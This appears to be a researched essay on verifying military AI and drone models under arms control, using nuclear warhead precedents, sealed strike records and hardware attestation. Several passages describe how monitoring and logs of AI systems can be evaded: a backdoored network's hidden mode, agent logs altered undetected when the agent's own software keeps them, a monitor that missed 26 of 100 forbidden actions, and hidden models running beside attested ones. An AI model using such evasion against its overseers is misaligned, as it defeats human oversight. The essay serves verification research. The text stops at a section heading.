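If a treaty limited the warheads themselves, an inspector would want to confirm that a sealed container held a real warhead before the host dismantled it. Gamma rays provide much better evidence of this than a neutron count. Each radioactive isotope emits them at characteristic energies, so a detailed spectrum shows which isotopes are present and in roughly what proportions. In 1989, American and Soviet scientists held a gamma-ray detector against a missile launcher on the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea and found plutonium and uranium-235 in the warhead inside. The spectrum can also give clues to how much material there is and what surrounds it, which a host wants to keep secret.

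An inspector from a country without nuclear weapons also faces a legal obstacle. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states to help other states acquire nuclear weapons and forbids those states to seek such help. According to Hoibraten (2011), Britain and Norway needed an information barrier in their joint study of how to verify dismantlement because of these rules and national security.

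An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a yes or no. In a typical design, a detector records the gamma-ray spectrum and passes it to a processor inside a shielded box. The processor calculates an agreed property, compares it with a threshold, lights a green or red lamp and erases the spectrum. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes the British-Norwegian device, which tests whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed value. A high ratio is typical of plutonium made for weapons.

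A plain lump of weapons plutonium would pass that test too. The device can exclude it by comparing the whole spectrum with one from a warhead known to be genuine. This test is stricter, but someone has to store the secret reference spectrum, and the inspector needs a reason to believe that the reference warhead was real. The INF inspectors solved the equivalent problem by choosing the reference missiles themselves and looking inside some of them, but an inspector would be much less likely to be allowed to look inside a warhead.

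### Why each side distrusts the device

If the inspector builds the barrier, the host has to consider whether it keeps a copy of the spectrum in hidden memory, transmits it by radio, or encodes it in tiny delays before the lamp comes on. Daley (2026) proposes in *Proving the Negative* that the host of an AI monitoring device should be able to check what the device collected, kept and disclosed.

If the host builds the barrier, the inspector has the opposite worry, that the device might show green for anything. Or it might work correctly in every test but switch to always showing green on a secret cue, such as a certain temperature or a weak radio signal. A neural network can have a similar hidden mode, which an inspector cannot find by testing the network.

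Each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private before it is used, but only one can be. The host will usually keep the device after the measurement because it may still contain secrets, so the inspector cannot take apart the unit that took the measurement.

Designers have tried to reduce the trust that each side needs. The two sides can design the device jointly, so that both know what every part should do. They can also build several copies and choose among them at random. For example, the host might supply ten units, from which the inspector picks one to use and four to take home and dismantle. The host's best odds of cheating undetected come from rigging two units, which gives about an 11 per cent chance that the inspector uses a rigged unit and finds nothing wrong with the other four. But it also gives the inspector a two in three chance of taking home at least one rigged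 unit.

This calculation assumes that dismantling a unit reveals any tampering. A modern processor has billions of transistors, too small to see with an ordinary microscope, and a few of them could hide a switch. In 2019, the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser therefore built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. It has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to photograph and compare with the known design. Its makers had no reason to plant a switch to interfere with warhead inspections, because they didn't know anyone would use the chip for them. Either side can also buy old ones second-hand. Someone could still tamper with a chip after buying it, or with the detector and the other electronics.

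In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check a warhead without recording its secret design. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads a set of non-electronic detectors with the "negative" of the pattern that a neutron beam would make after passing through a genuine warhead. If the beam then passes through a matching warhead, the negative and the new pattern add up to a uniform blank. A different object leaves visible marks. The host prepares one set of detectors for the reference warhead and another for the one under test, and the inspector decides at random which set to use with which warhead. A host that prepares a negative designed to hide a fake therefore has about an even chance of exposure each time, and its chance of escaping five rounds is about 3 per cent. In a 2016 experiment with metal cubes in place of warheads, the method distinguished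 different arrangements of the cubes. It still needs a reference warhead that the inspector believes is real.

### What the trials found

Early trials showed the conflict between access and secrecy. In Field Test 34, a 1967 US exercise, inspectors with more access were better at spotting fake weapons but also learned more classified information.

In 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative to find a way for the agency to check plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning secrets. In related work in 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors an information barrier measuring a real US weapon component. The visitors saw only lamps, which indicated whether the object had several properties expected of a weapon component. A monitoring circuit shut the system down if anyone opened it. The demonstration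 showed that a barrier could work on a classified object, but the visitors had no independent way to know whether the lamps reflected the measurements. The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, and neither country put its methods into regular use.

Britain and Norway began working together in 2007 on how to verify the dismantlement of nuclear warheads. According to Hoibraten, no state with nuclear weapons had done this with a state without them before. In their exercises, Norway played "Torland", an imaginary nuclear state, and Britain played "Luvania", an imaginary non-nuclear one. Luvania's inspectors made a familiarisation visit in 2008. In June 2009 they returned to monitor the dismantlement of a mock weapon, which contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, and tested two jointly designed prototypes of the barrier. In 2010 the countries swapped roles for an exercise that focused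 more on how a site's safety and security rules affect an inspection.

The exercises gave both countries practice in letting inspectors into a sensitive site under escort. Inspectors could track a container between rooms with seals and continuous observation, but these methods could not show that it had held a real weapon to begin with. Confirming that depended on the information barrier. A cobalt source could test whether the equipment worked, but not how well it would recognise a warhead. By 2015 the device was analysing plutonium, and *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* said the project was also considering how to interpret its results in realistic conditions. Nobody has yet used an information barrier to verify warhead dismantlement under a treaty between rivals.

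To rely less on measuring warheads, Pomper and colleagues propose giving each one a cryptographic identifier and comparing its recorded movements with data from the trucks, cranes and storage sites that handle it. A host that wanted to cheat would have to keep many separate records consistent. A force could track its model updates in a similar way, but copying a file doesn't involve trucks or cranes, so a rival would have fewer records to compare.

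### How far the comparison extends to AI

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds grounds for cautious optimism in this record. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. Weaker ones failed, notably an IAEA system that concentrated on the sites states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments then strengthened the rules. Comparing hashes has the same weakness as that earlier IAEA system, because it leaves out undeclared models.

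Baker concludes that, with preparation, states could make the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties no harder than those nuclear arms control has managed. They would need affordable ways to inspect AI chips without exposing secrets, and a limited verification system that they could expand quickly if they later wanted to. The two superpowers set precedents for sharing sensitive information, by telling each other where their nuclear bases were, and for starting small, by accepting inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

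The record of "no known major failures" may be incomplete, since an undetected failure would not appear in it. Detection does not guarantee compliance either. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, and Russia later produced and deployed a banned missile. The United States detected the violation but could not get Russia to give up the missile, and left the treaty in 2019.

Baker's argument is about training large models on thousands of specialised chips. It may also apply to a remote model, but it is much less useful for a small detector on board a weapon, which does not need such chips.

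Fujimoto and Benz are more pessimistic because they see no AI equivalent of the neutron count. They are mainly concerned with predicting whether a system will cause harm, which is harder than identifying its model, but their objection applies to identification too. A warhead emits neutrons whether or not its owner wants it to, while memory chips look the same whichever weights they hold. Inspectors normally have to read the weights through a computer, which the host may control.

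In another respect, models are easier to verify than warheads. Nuclear scientists have spent decades looking for a way to compare a secret object with a secret reference and reveal only whether they match. For files, a hash does nearly the same job immediately. The hard part is making sure the hash comes from the weights the weapon is using. Even a 6502 could probably hash a six-megabyte detector within hours, although it could not run the detector at a useful speed. But if the mission computer sent it the declared file while running another, the old processor, though trustworthy, would hash the declared file correctly and the result would not show which model was in use.

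A match would also stay valid for less time for an AI model than for a warhead. Once inspectors have measured a warhead, they can seal its container and come back later to check the seal. A seal on a drone's case does not prevent an update by radio. It would be as useful as the warhead seal only if the drone's memory could not be rewritten, or if the drone recorded every change in a way that the host could not alter.

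Whether an information barrier is needed depends on who is checking. A force that owns its model can read the file directly. A barrier might suit a supplier that wants to know whether its model is running on a customer's classified network, because the customer could answer yes or no without revealing its targets or messages. The two would have a contract and could design the device together. If a rival state were checking, the device would have to withstand the inspected government's efforts to rig it, a problem the warhead trials did not solve.

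States that wanted to start small, as Baker suggests, would have little current practice to build on. On-site inspections under New START stopped in 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and never resumed. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) studied 128 arms control agreements and found that states concluded 17 with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

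## Proposals for inspecting weapons and sealing records of their use

Researchers have had little current inspection practice to build on, so they have designed systems for AI weapons on paper. In *AI Verification* (2021), Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors examine only the parts of a weapon that fire it. Gubrud and Altmann propose leaving the software closed and sealing evidence that a person ordered each attack. Mittelsteadt offers "possibilities, not answers", and Gubrud and Altmann offer a "conceptual sketch". Neither design appears to have reached a prototype or a trial. When Altmann restated the recording scheme in 2024, he wrote that it still needed development and testing.

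### Opening only the parts that fire the weapon

Mittelsteadt points out that a drone is a collection of subsystems, such as sensors, navigation, communications and weapon release, which often have their own code. An inspector who treats the drone as one block of software has to read all of it. Mittelsteadt asks whether any AI in the drone could control a particular function, such as the use of force, rather than which model the drone runs.

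The host and the inspector would first agree which subsystems to open. In an open subsystem, which Mittelsteadt calls a verification zone, the inspector may examine the code and hardware and trace where instructions come from. The rest of the drone is a quarantine zone, which stays closed, and the inspector assumes that it contains AI. The host then only has to show that nothing in the quarantine zone can reach the trigger, rather than prove that a program is absent, and it can keep its operating system and targeting software secret.

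The two kinds of zone meet at a checkpoint. The simplest checkpoint is a gap, with no wire or radio link between the closed part and the weapon release. Otherwise, it is a short program that accepts only certain instructions from certain senders. For example, it might let a navigation AI send target coordinates to the weapon but block an instruction to fire. Every order has to go through this program, so an inspector can concentrate on it, and engineers could keep it simple enough to read and perhaps to prove correct.

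Mittelsteadt's example is a military drone that must not use force unless a human orders it. For a small drone with a mission computer and a separate release circuit, the inspection would go roughly as follows:

1. The two governments agree that the release circuit is open, along with anything that may send it orders. The fuel or battery system stays closed because it has no bearing on the question. So does the mission computer, where the neural network runs.
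2. The inspector checks that the release circuit contains no AI of its own.
3. The inspector follows every connection into the circuit back to its source.
4. If an order to release could come from the mission computer, the inspector has to assume that an AI could give it, and the drone fails. If orders can come only from a human operator, through components that are all open, the drone passes.

The third step is difficult because the operator's order arrives by radio, and a military radio contains encryption hardware that few governments would show a rival. To avoid inspecting the radio, the operator's console could sign each order with a secret key, and the checkpoint could verify the signature. The uninspected radio could then carry an order but not forge one. But the host could have put a copy of the key in the mission computer, or written a program that issues orders from the console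 without the operator. The inspector would therefore have to examine the console too, and would still have to trust that the host had not copied the key.

The design also fits some weapons better than others. A munition like the Lancet releases nothing, because it attacks by steering itself into the target. A checkpoint could control the signal that arms its fuze, but if the operator arms it a kilometre away, the closed model still determines what it hits. Opening the steering software to inspection as well would expose what the host most wants to protect. A drone that drops a bomb has a milder form of this problem if the checkpoint accepts coordinates from an AI, because the model then determines where to attack, even though a person decides when.

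Few existing weapons would pass such an inspection without being rebuilt. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that the subsystems of current weapons are often too interconnected to separate, that a checkpoint may slow the weapons down, and that openness makes them easier to hack. He expects states to adopt the design gradually as they develop new weapons, and to keep their most secret technology out of any part they must open to inspection. He cites chemical disarmament as a precedent for such slow change. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and finished destroying its stockpile in 2023.

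Even a perfect inspection of this kind would not identify the model, because the targeting network sits in the part closed to inspectors. The host could replace the network as often as it liked without breaking the agreement. This may not matter for a treaty that only requires a human to give the order, but a supplier or test authority could not use the inspection to find out which version a drone carries.

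### Looking for AI chips

An inspector might examine a subsystem's chips instead of its software. Chips specialised for neural networks do many multiplications in parallel, use rounded numbers and have fast access to memory. Mittelsteadt suggested that AI probably does not control a subsystem that has no such chip and no connection to a part that might have one. He cited a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that chips built only for AI would make up 70 per cent of those in AI systems within five years, which would let an inspector recognise most such systems by their chips.

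Those five years are now over, and some drones fit the pattern. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, finds targets by itself and carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer module made for running neural networks.

However, a drone can do without an AI chip. A detector with three million weights needs very roughly eight billion arithmetic operations to process a picture 640 pixels square. The ordinary processor in a cheap single-board computer can do perhaps 80 billion a second, enough for ten pictures. Halving the picture's width and height cuts the work to a quarter, which allows about forty pictures a second. That is enough to follow a truck, although the drone would have to be closer to recognise it. Mittelsteadt warned that ordinary processors may be enough for small drones, in which case the absence of an AI chip proves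 little. He expected the method to work better on large, expensive systems that have to react quickly.

Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, is more confident. He accepts that an AI chip does not prove a drone is autonomous, since the chip may only help a human operator, but argues that the lack of a chip is strong evidence that a drone is not autonomous. This looks wrong for small drones. His own essay cites paintball turrets, built by hobbyists, that aim and fire by themselves as an example of how little a simple autonomous weapon requires.

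False positives are also becoming more likely, because many inexpensive processors, including some made for cameras and phones, now have a small neural accelerator on the same chip as the ordinary cores. An inspector who counted every such chip as a sign of AI would flag drones that use the chip only to compress video.

A chip inspection reveals even less about which model a drone runs, since the same chip can run any network that fits. Inspectors can rule out some models by size. A board with eight gigabytes of memory has no room for a language model whose weights take up 400 gigabytes, so a host that claimed to run one would be lying or running it in a data centre. But they can't tell apart two versions of a small detector by inspecting the chip. Mittelsteadt himself sees chip inspection as a first pass to decide which weapons need a closer look.

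### Comparing hashes between visits

Mittelsteadt accepts that an inspection gives certainty only "in the very short term", because the host can change the software afterwards. He proposes that inspectors keep a hash of the software they inspect, hash it again at the next visit, and compare the two.

He would let inspectors hash either an open zone or the drone's entire code. If the hash covers the closed part too, inspectors could check the model's identity by confirming that the secret targeting network is unchanged, without learning its weights. But a device still has to read those weights to compute the hash, and neither side will trust the other's device to do it. This is the same information barrier problem that arises in inspecting warheads.

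Matching hashes also don't show what the drone ran in the months between inspections, because the host can reload the declared file before each visit. Unannounced visits help only if inspectors reach the drone before a technician can reload the file, and at most military bases getting through entry security would take too long. Mittelsteadt therefore suggests fitting drones with a device that regularly broadcasts the hash of their software, a form of attestation, or with a sensor that monitors their radio emissions for unfamiliar patterns.

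As an alternative to hashing, he considers giving inspectors the code itself, scrambled so that it still runs but nobody can easily interpret it. They could compare it line by line with what they find later. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, estimated at the time that someone could undo the best available scrambling in about a day. A more basic objection for a targeting model is that a rival could test decoys on a working copy, however well the host had scrambled it.

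### How many drones to check

Inspectors would rarely have time to examine a whole fleet. Suppose a host has 1,000 drones, of which 50 carry a model other than the declared one, and an inspector examines some at random. The first drone has a 950 in 1,000 chance of carrying the declared model. If it does, 949 of the remaining 999 do too, and so on. The chance that n drones in a row all pass is therefore:

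(950/1,000) × (949/999) × … × ((951 − n)/(1,001 − n))

An inspector needs to examine 57 drones to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50 that the host has altered. The chance of finding none is 5.2 per cent after 56 drones and 4.9 per cent after 57. The number the inspector needs to examine rises steeply if the host has altered fewer.

| Drones carrying another model, out of 1,000 | Drones to examine for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
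|---|---|
| 100 | 29 |
| 50 | 57 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 1 | 950 |

The number of drones an inspector needs to examine depends much more on the share the host has altered than on the size of the fleet. If 500 drones out of 10,000 carry another model, examining 59 chosen at random gives the inspector a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

Before choosing a sample, the inspector has to decide how many altered drones would matter. Mittelsteadt quotes a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who considered verification effective if it caught any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Fifty altered drones might change the outcome of a raid but probably not of a war. If a single drone could do unacceptable harm, such as by killing a head of state, sampling is unsuitable.

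The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses which drones to examine, that the host's list of drones is complete, and that an examination always detects a drone running a different model. If examinations miss half of the altered drones, the inspector needs to examine about twice as many. If the host keeps fifty drones in an unlisted warehouse, no sample from the list will include them.

A clean result is also valid only until the next update, which replaces the file in every drone, including the 57 that the inspector examined. After that, the inspector has no evidence about what any of them carry. If the update was legitimate, all 1,000 drones will fail a comparison with the old hash, so the host would have to declare a new hash and the inspector would have to draw a new sample. Monthly updates would therefore require 684 examinations a year. A force checking its own drones can confirm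 the hash on each one during the update instead of sampling.

### Sealing the record of each attack

The scheme that Gubrud and Altmann propose for checking afterwards whether a human ordered an attack relies on two kinds of recorder. A black box stores the full record of the attack and belongs to the state that carried it out. A glass box stores only a hash of that record and the time, and takes its name from the fact that its hardware and software are public, so either side can study the design. In their 2013 paper and Altmann's later version, the sequence is this:

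1. At a console, an operator selects a target and gives the order to attack. The black box stores the video and data that the operator saw, a film of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The codes might be held in physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
2. A glass box at the console takes the part of the record that covers the selection of the target and the order. It computes the hash of this part and adds the time of the order. The result is a "use of force identifier".
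3. When the weapon fires, another glass box on the weapon stores the time and a hash of the weapon's own data. It may detect the firing by itself, rely on a signal from the weapon, or both.
4. Immediately after the attack, the console sends the identifier over the radio link to the glass box on the weapon, which stores it as evidence that the two were in contact.
5. Inspectors from a treaty body visit periodically to download the contents of the glass boxes and check that they are working and correctly installed. The full records stay with the state.
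6. Months later, when the information no longer affects the fighting, the treaty body can ask for the record of a particular attack. It recomputes the hash and compares it with the one it holds.

The treaty body might choose attacks at random or in response to suspicious behavior, such as a weapon reacting faster than a person could or a swarm splitting into more groups than its operators could plausibly control.

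In 1990 the American physicist Richard Garwin proposed using cryptographic commitments to declare NATO and Soviet conventional forces in Europe, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025). These commitments let a party commit to a secret record and open it later.

Altmann expects the technical and financial burden to be small because armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks. He also argues that a thief who stole the treaty body's database would gain no useful intelligence. This is true of the hashes, but each one comes with a time, so the thief could learn how many attacks a force carried out and when. A state at war might well object to that risk. The treaty body would also need a complete record to recompute its hash, so the glass box would have to hash each part separately if a state wanted to show the film of the operator but withhold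 the sensor data.

### What the seals would expose

If a state edited a record after the attack, the hash would no longer match, which would reveal the change. If it deleted the record, the hash would show that one had existed, although the state could say it had lost the file. If the weapon attacked without a human order, its glass box would record a firing with no identifier from a console. If the state approved the attack only after the weapon fired, the records would show the approval coming after the firing.

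The check on timing needs accurate clocks. Suppose the operator gives the order at 14:02:10.4 and the weapon fires at 14:02:11.2. If the weapon's clock is one second slow, a lawful attack appears to have started before the order. If a dishonest host sets the clock one second fast, a weapon that fired half a second before the order appears to have fired after it. Designers could remove the problem by having the console send the identifier before the attack instead of after it, and preventing the weapon from firing until the identifier arrives. The weapon's glass box could then record the sequence of events using one clock, but the attack would be slightly delayed.

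Sealing records would not stop other kinds of cheating. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a design for auditing AI software in companies, notes that a hash can show a record existed and has not changed, but not that it is true or that anyone authorised the action. A glass box seals whatever data reaches it, so the host could feed the console staged footage of an operator. A real operator could also approve every target within a second of seeing it, but the film would at least show this, unlike a log that records only "approved".

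Omissions are more serious. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted or invented entries in an AI agent's activity log. The log was a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, so later edits show up. When the software that ran the agent kept the log, the chain exposed none of the 28 changes, but a log that researchers kept outside that software exposed all 28. For the same reason, the glass box on a weapon should detect the firing with its own sensor, such as a switch on the bomb rack. If it depends on a signal from the weapon's computer, a host can hide an attack by suppressing the signal. Gubrud and Altmann leave both options open.

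By contrast, *Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (2024) proposes a single tamper-proof box on the drone that records all sensor data and the actions taken in response, holds the mission's tasks, and acts as the on-board command centre. This may be convenient for the force that owns the drone, but it would reassure a rival much less, because the computer that keeps the record also controls the actions being recorded.

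The seals also do not cover weapons without a glass box. States would have to register every remotely operated weapon, and inspectors would need other ways to find unregistered ones. A state could also remove the boxes on the first day of a war. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses this weakness in chips that report on a military system without restricting it. The owner can stop the reports at any time, but the arrangement may still last if both sides want it and each can retaliate in kind.

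The scheme is weak by Nitze's standard, because a treaty body that asks for a record a year later cannot protect the side that lost the battle. Gubrud thinks the prospect of exposure would be enough to deter states, particularly if the treaty body also had a quota of random checks. That seems plausible for a state that cares about its reputation and expects to survive the war, but less plausible for one that fears defeat.

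### Munitions that destroy themselves

A munition that explodes on impact destroys its glass box, so Altmann proposes that the munition send its data to the control station immediately before the attack. The station would then compute and store both hashes. He says the detailed rules for these weapons still need to be worked out.

This variant is much less convincing than the original. With a reusable drone, the host would have to falsify matching evidence in two places, one of which might be over enemy territory at the time, whereas a one-way munition leaves evidence only at the host's console. The data also stop when the link does, so if an enemy jammed the munition over its last few hundred metres, the record would not show what it did there. Designers put models on board partly to handle that stretch. If a human chose a truck, and the model then lost it behind some trees and picked another,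 the sealed record would show only the order to attack the first. Small one-way drones are now among the most common weapons in Ukraine, so this gap would affect a large share of attacks.

### Adding the model to the record

The glass-box scheme shows at best that a person gave an order. It doesn't identify the model that drew the box around the truck or added the label "truck, 0.86", and two drones running different models could produce equally valid records. The film might show whether the operator relied on that label or looked at the raw video, which matters because Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to judge targets without depending on machine recognition.

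The obvious remedy is to put the model's hash into the record before the glass box seals it. The VeritasChain Standards Organization, which promotes tamper-evident logs for AI, comes close to this in a 2026 post, *Building a Cryptographic Flight Recorder for Military AI*. Its design requires exactly one human decision for every strike that an AI recommends, and includes the commander's review time in the signed evidence. Each event has fields for the AI system's name and version, but none for a hash of the weights. The sample code also leaves the version field out when it computes the event's hash, so someone could change the version later without breaking the chain. Even an unaltered name and version would not identify the weights, because a technician can load a different file under the same label.

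*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal registry for all kinds of AI systems, including those used in defence. A force would register each autonomous system with a cryptographic commitment to its identity and state, and tie the weapon's legal review to that registered state. Later checks would show whether the system had changed since the review, and an unauthorised update could end its authority to act. For each action, the system would record which version of its rules applied, the resulting decision and a hash of the input. An investigator could then use the registry to connect an attack to a model, provided that nobody had swapped the model between two checks.

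Blycha and colleagues use the example of a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. Its enforcement chip blocks any manoeuvre outside the mission plan and sends back its records when the radio link returns. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. The registry would mainly serve a state that wants to hold its own officers to account, and a rival state would have no particular reason to trust it.

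Proposals for civilian AI treaties include similar measures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes hashing a model's weights and code when it is trained, evaluated and deployed, and keeping a signed history of its versions. It estimates that the technology is one to four years from being ready. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes that a force's own staff be able to see which model, version, data and rules were used to produce each output. An honest force could use this information to find out what went wrong, even if the records were not sealed.

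None of these proposals requires a treaty. Altmann suggests that before any treaty exists, states could give their hashes to a trusted intermediary, which would confirm on request that a record is authentic. A supplier and its customer could do the same. The customer would deposit a sealed record of each model it loaded and open it only in a dispute, so the supplier would not learn about missions unrelated to the contract.

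If the record included the model's hash, a host would at least have to declare at the time of the attack which model it was using. An investigator could later demand the file with that hash, run it on the recorded video and check whether it draws the same boxes. But a drone with enough computing power could run a hidden model alongside the declared one, steer by the hidden one and record the declared one's boxes, so that both the hash and the boxes would match. To catch this, the investigator would have to compare the boxes with where the drone actually flew, or have some hardware-based assurance of which program controlled it.

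## Attestation: having the hardware report its own software

A drone's processor can supply some of that assurance itself. In attestation, a computer hashes the software it loads, and a protected component of the processor signs the result with a secret key that ordinary software cannot read. This component and its key are called the root of trust. An inspector who trusts them can learn what the computer loaded without trusting its operating system or the host's technicians.

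### From power-on to a signed report

A computer starts in stages. A small program fixed in the chip loads a larger one, which loads the operating system, which loads the applications. In secure boot, each stage checks a digital signature on the next and refuses to run software without a valid one. This stops an intruder who lacks the signing key, but not the host, which usually holds the key and can sign any software. Secure boot also gives an inspector no evidence to examine.

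Measured boot produces evidence but blocks nothing. Each stage hashes the next before running it, and the chip adds the hash to a register that software can extend but not overwrite. If the register holds R and the next program has the hash m, the new value is:

R′ = hash(R followed by m)

The register's final value depends on every program that ran and on their order. A tampered program cannot reset the register to the expected value afterwards, because it would have to find an input that produces a given hash.

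An inspector could then check a drone as follows:

1. The drone powers on and measures each program as it loads.
2. The inspector sends the drone a long random number, the challenge, which nobody has used before.
3. The root of trust signs the register's value together with the challenge.
4. The inspector checks the signature with the chip's public key, which the chip's maker has certified as belonging to a genuine chip.
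5. The inspector confirms that the report contains the new challenge. Without this step, the host could replay a report that it saved on a day when the drone was running the declared software.
6. The inspector compares the measurement with the expected value for the declared software.

An inspector who has the software can compute the expected value. If the host keeps the software secret, the inspector can only compare the report with a value that the host declared earlier. A match shows that the software has not changed since then, but not what it does. Even a large fleet needs few expected values. A thousand drones with two types of processor and monthly updates need only 24 a year.

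Many processors also offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area that isolates a program from the rest of the computer and can attest to that program. The operating system cannot read or alter the program inside, so the inspector does not need to verify all the other software on the machine.

### Adding the weights

Measured boot normally covers programs, but a model's weights are usually stored in a data file that a program opens later. A valid report can therefore cover the detection program but not the weights, the numbers that determine what it detects. Two designs from 2026 also cover the weights, for language models on a server with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 AI chip.

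*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) considers several parties who want one model to process their private data on a server that none of them trusts. A program inside the trusted execution environment hashes the model's weights once, at startup. For each answer, it hashes together the instructions, the input, the hash of the weights and the output, then signs the result along with a fresh challenge. Anyone who knows the correct hash of the weights can then confirm that a particular model gave a particular answer, without seeing the weights.

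Hashing the weights took between 58 and 65 seconds for three models with seven to nine billion weights. At two bytes a weight, that is roughly 270 megabytes a second. A six-megabyte detector would take about 0.02 seconds at that speed, and a 400-gigabyte language model about 25 minutes. In a question-answering test, signing each result in hardware added 0.07 to 0.13 per cent to the running time. The increase fell to between 0.003 and 0.005 per cent when the hardware attested once to a new key inside the protected area and that key signed everything else. These figures exclude the overhead of using a trusted execution environment, which was below 7 per cent in earlier benchmarks.

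*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, which are models that call other programs to carry out tasks. It is meant for regulators who want to watch a company's model without receiving its weights. The system ties each step to the hash of the weights and puts the steps in a hash chain, and one hardware report covers the whole chain. The report took about 4 milliseconds and each ordinary signature about 0.1 milliseconds. Together, the checks and records added less than 1 per cent overhead.

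Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle to attestation. A drone camera that takes thirty frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame. A 4-millisecond report on every frame would take 12 per cent of that time, and a 0.1-millisecond signature would take 0.3 per cent. A small mission computer would be slower than a server, but it could sign one hash a second that covers all thirty frames.

### Small devices, drones and broken links

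Researchers first tried to attest small devices without special hardware. In 2004, Seshadri, Perrig and colleagues published SWATT, a method that relies on timing. The inspector sends a challenge, and the device must compute a checksum of its memory in an order that depends on the challenge. A device with altered memory can give the right answer only if it checks at every step whether it is about to read an altered part, and substitutes the original contents if so. On the simple microcontroller they used, these extra checks made the calculation about 13 per cent slower, which an inspector could measure.

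In 2009, Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues showed ways around such methods. In one, an attacker compresses the original program to make room for hidden code, then unpacks it during the check. Timing also works only if the inspector knows exactly how fast the device is and that no other computer is helping it. A host could speed up a drone's processor or have a faster computer answer the challenge, so software-only timing is a poor choice for checking a rival.

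Later designs added a little hardware. VRASED, which De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues published in 2019, is a small circuit that lets only one fixed program on a microcontroller read the secret key. Its designers used software tools to prove that the circuit and program together have the security properties they wanted. Measuring four kilobytes of memory took about 0.45 seconds on a processor running at eight megahertz. The device could do nothing else during that time, which would be dangerous for a flight controller that must adjust the motors hundreds of times a second. A drone built this way would have to attest on the ground or use a separate processor.

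In 2019, Abera, Bahmani and colleagues addressed part of this problem for drones with DIAT, a system they built on a real flight controller. When one drone sends another data, such as its position, the sender attests only the parts of its software that handled the data, instead of the whole program. In 2018, Liu, Hojjati and colleagues used the protected area of a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, to sign a drone's GPS readings. The operator could later use the signed readings to prove that the drone had stayed out of forbidden airspace. Both projects show that attestation is practical on hardware of this size, but neither attested a neural network that chooses targets.

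Sending a device a fresh challenge requires a link, which an enemy may jam. ERASMUS, a 2018 design by Carpent, Tsudik and Rattanavipanon, has a device measure itself on a schedule and store the results for an inspector to collect later. A drone that flies for forty minutes without a link and measures itself once a minute returns with about forty records, but a model that someone loaded and removed between two measurements won't appear in them. An unpredictable schedule makes such a swap riskier for the host. A munition that destroys its records on impact leaves nothing to collect, so its last report is normally the one before launch.

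### Changes after the measurement

An attestation report describes the software as it was when the computer hashed it. Duddu and He's system hashes the weights once and relies on the trusted execution environment to keep them unchanged. On a drone without such protection, another program could alter the weights in working memory after takeoff, and the register would still hold the old value.

In 2021, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues proposed RATA, a circuit that records the time of the last write to a device's program memory and includes it in the signed report. This would help an inspector who visits twice a year. If the host reloaded the declared file an hour before the visit, the hash would match but the report would show the recent change. But RATA is for microcontrollers with very little memory, and nobody seems to have built an equivalent for a mission computer with gigabytes of it.

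The measurement may also leave out something important. In KNOX, an attested monitor checks each action before the agent takes it, but cannot detect what a program does internally once it starts. The monitor alone stopped the forbidden action in 74 of 100 test cases, and adding filters in the operating system stopped all 100. However, the hardware report covers the system at launch and does not directly show that those filters were installed. Duddu and colleagues suggest adding them to the measurement.

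A drone could have the same weakness in its settings. If its designers measure the programs and the weights but not the settings file, someone can lower the threshold for attacking without changing the report. The inspector and the host therefore have to agree on everything the measurement includes.

### The second computer

Even a perfect report describes only the computer that produced it. A host could leave the declared model running on the mission computer, which would pass every challenge with a genuine attestation, and connect the motors and the weapon release to a hidden board or a radio receiver, so that the declared model no longer controlled the weapon.

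A similar problem has appeared in data centres. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could let a customer verify a genuine server while sending the customer's data to a different machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. An attacker in a data centre has to divert a connection between other parties, but a host that builds its own drones has an easier task because it controls all the wiring.

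To establish that the attested computer controls the weapon, the inspector has to examine the wiring, or the weapon has to reject commands from any other source.

### A root of trust made by one side

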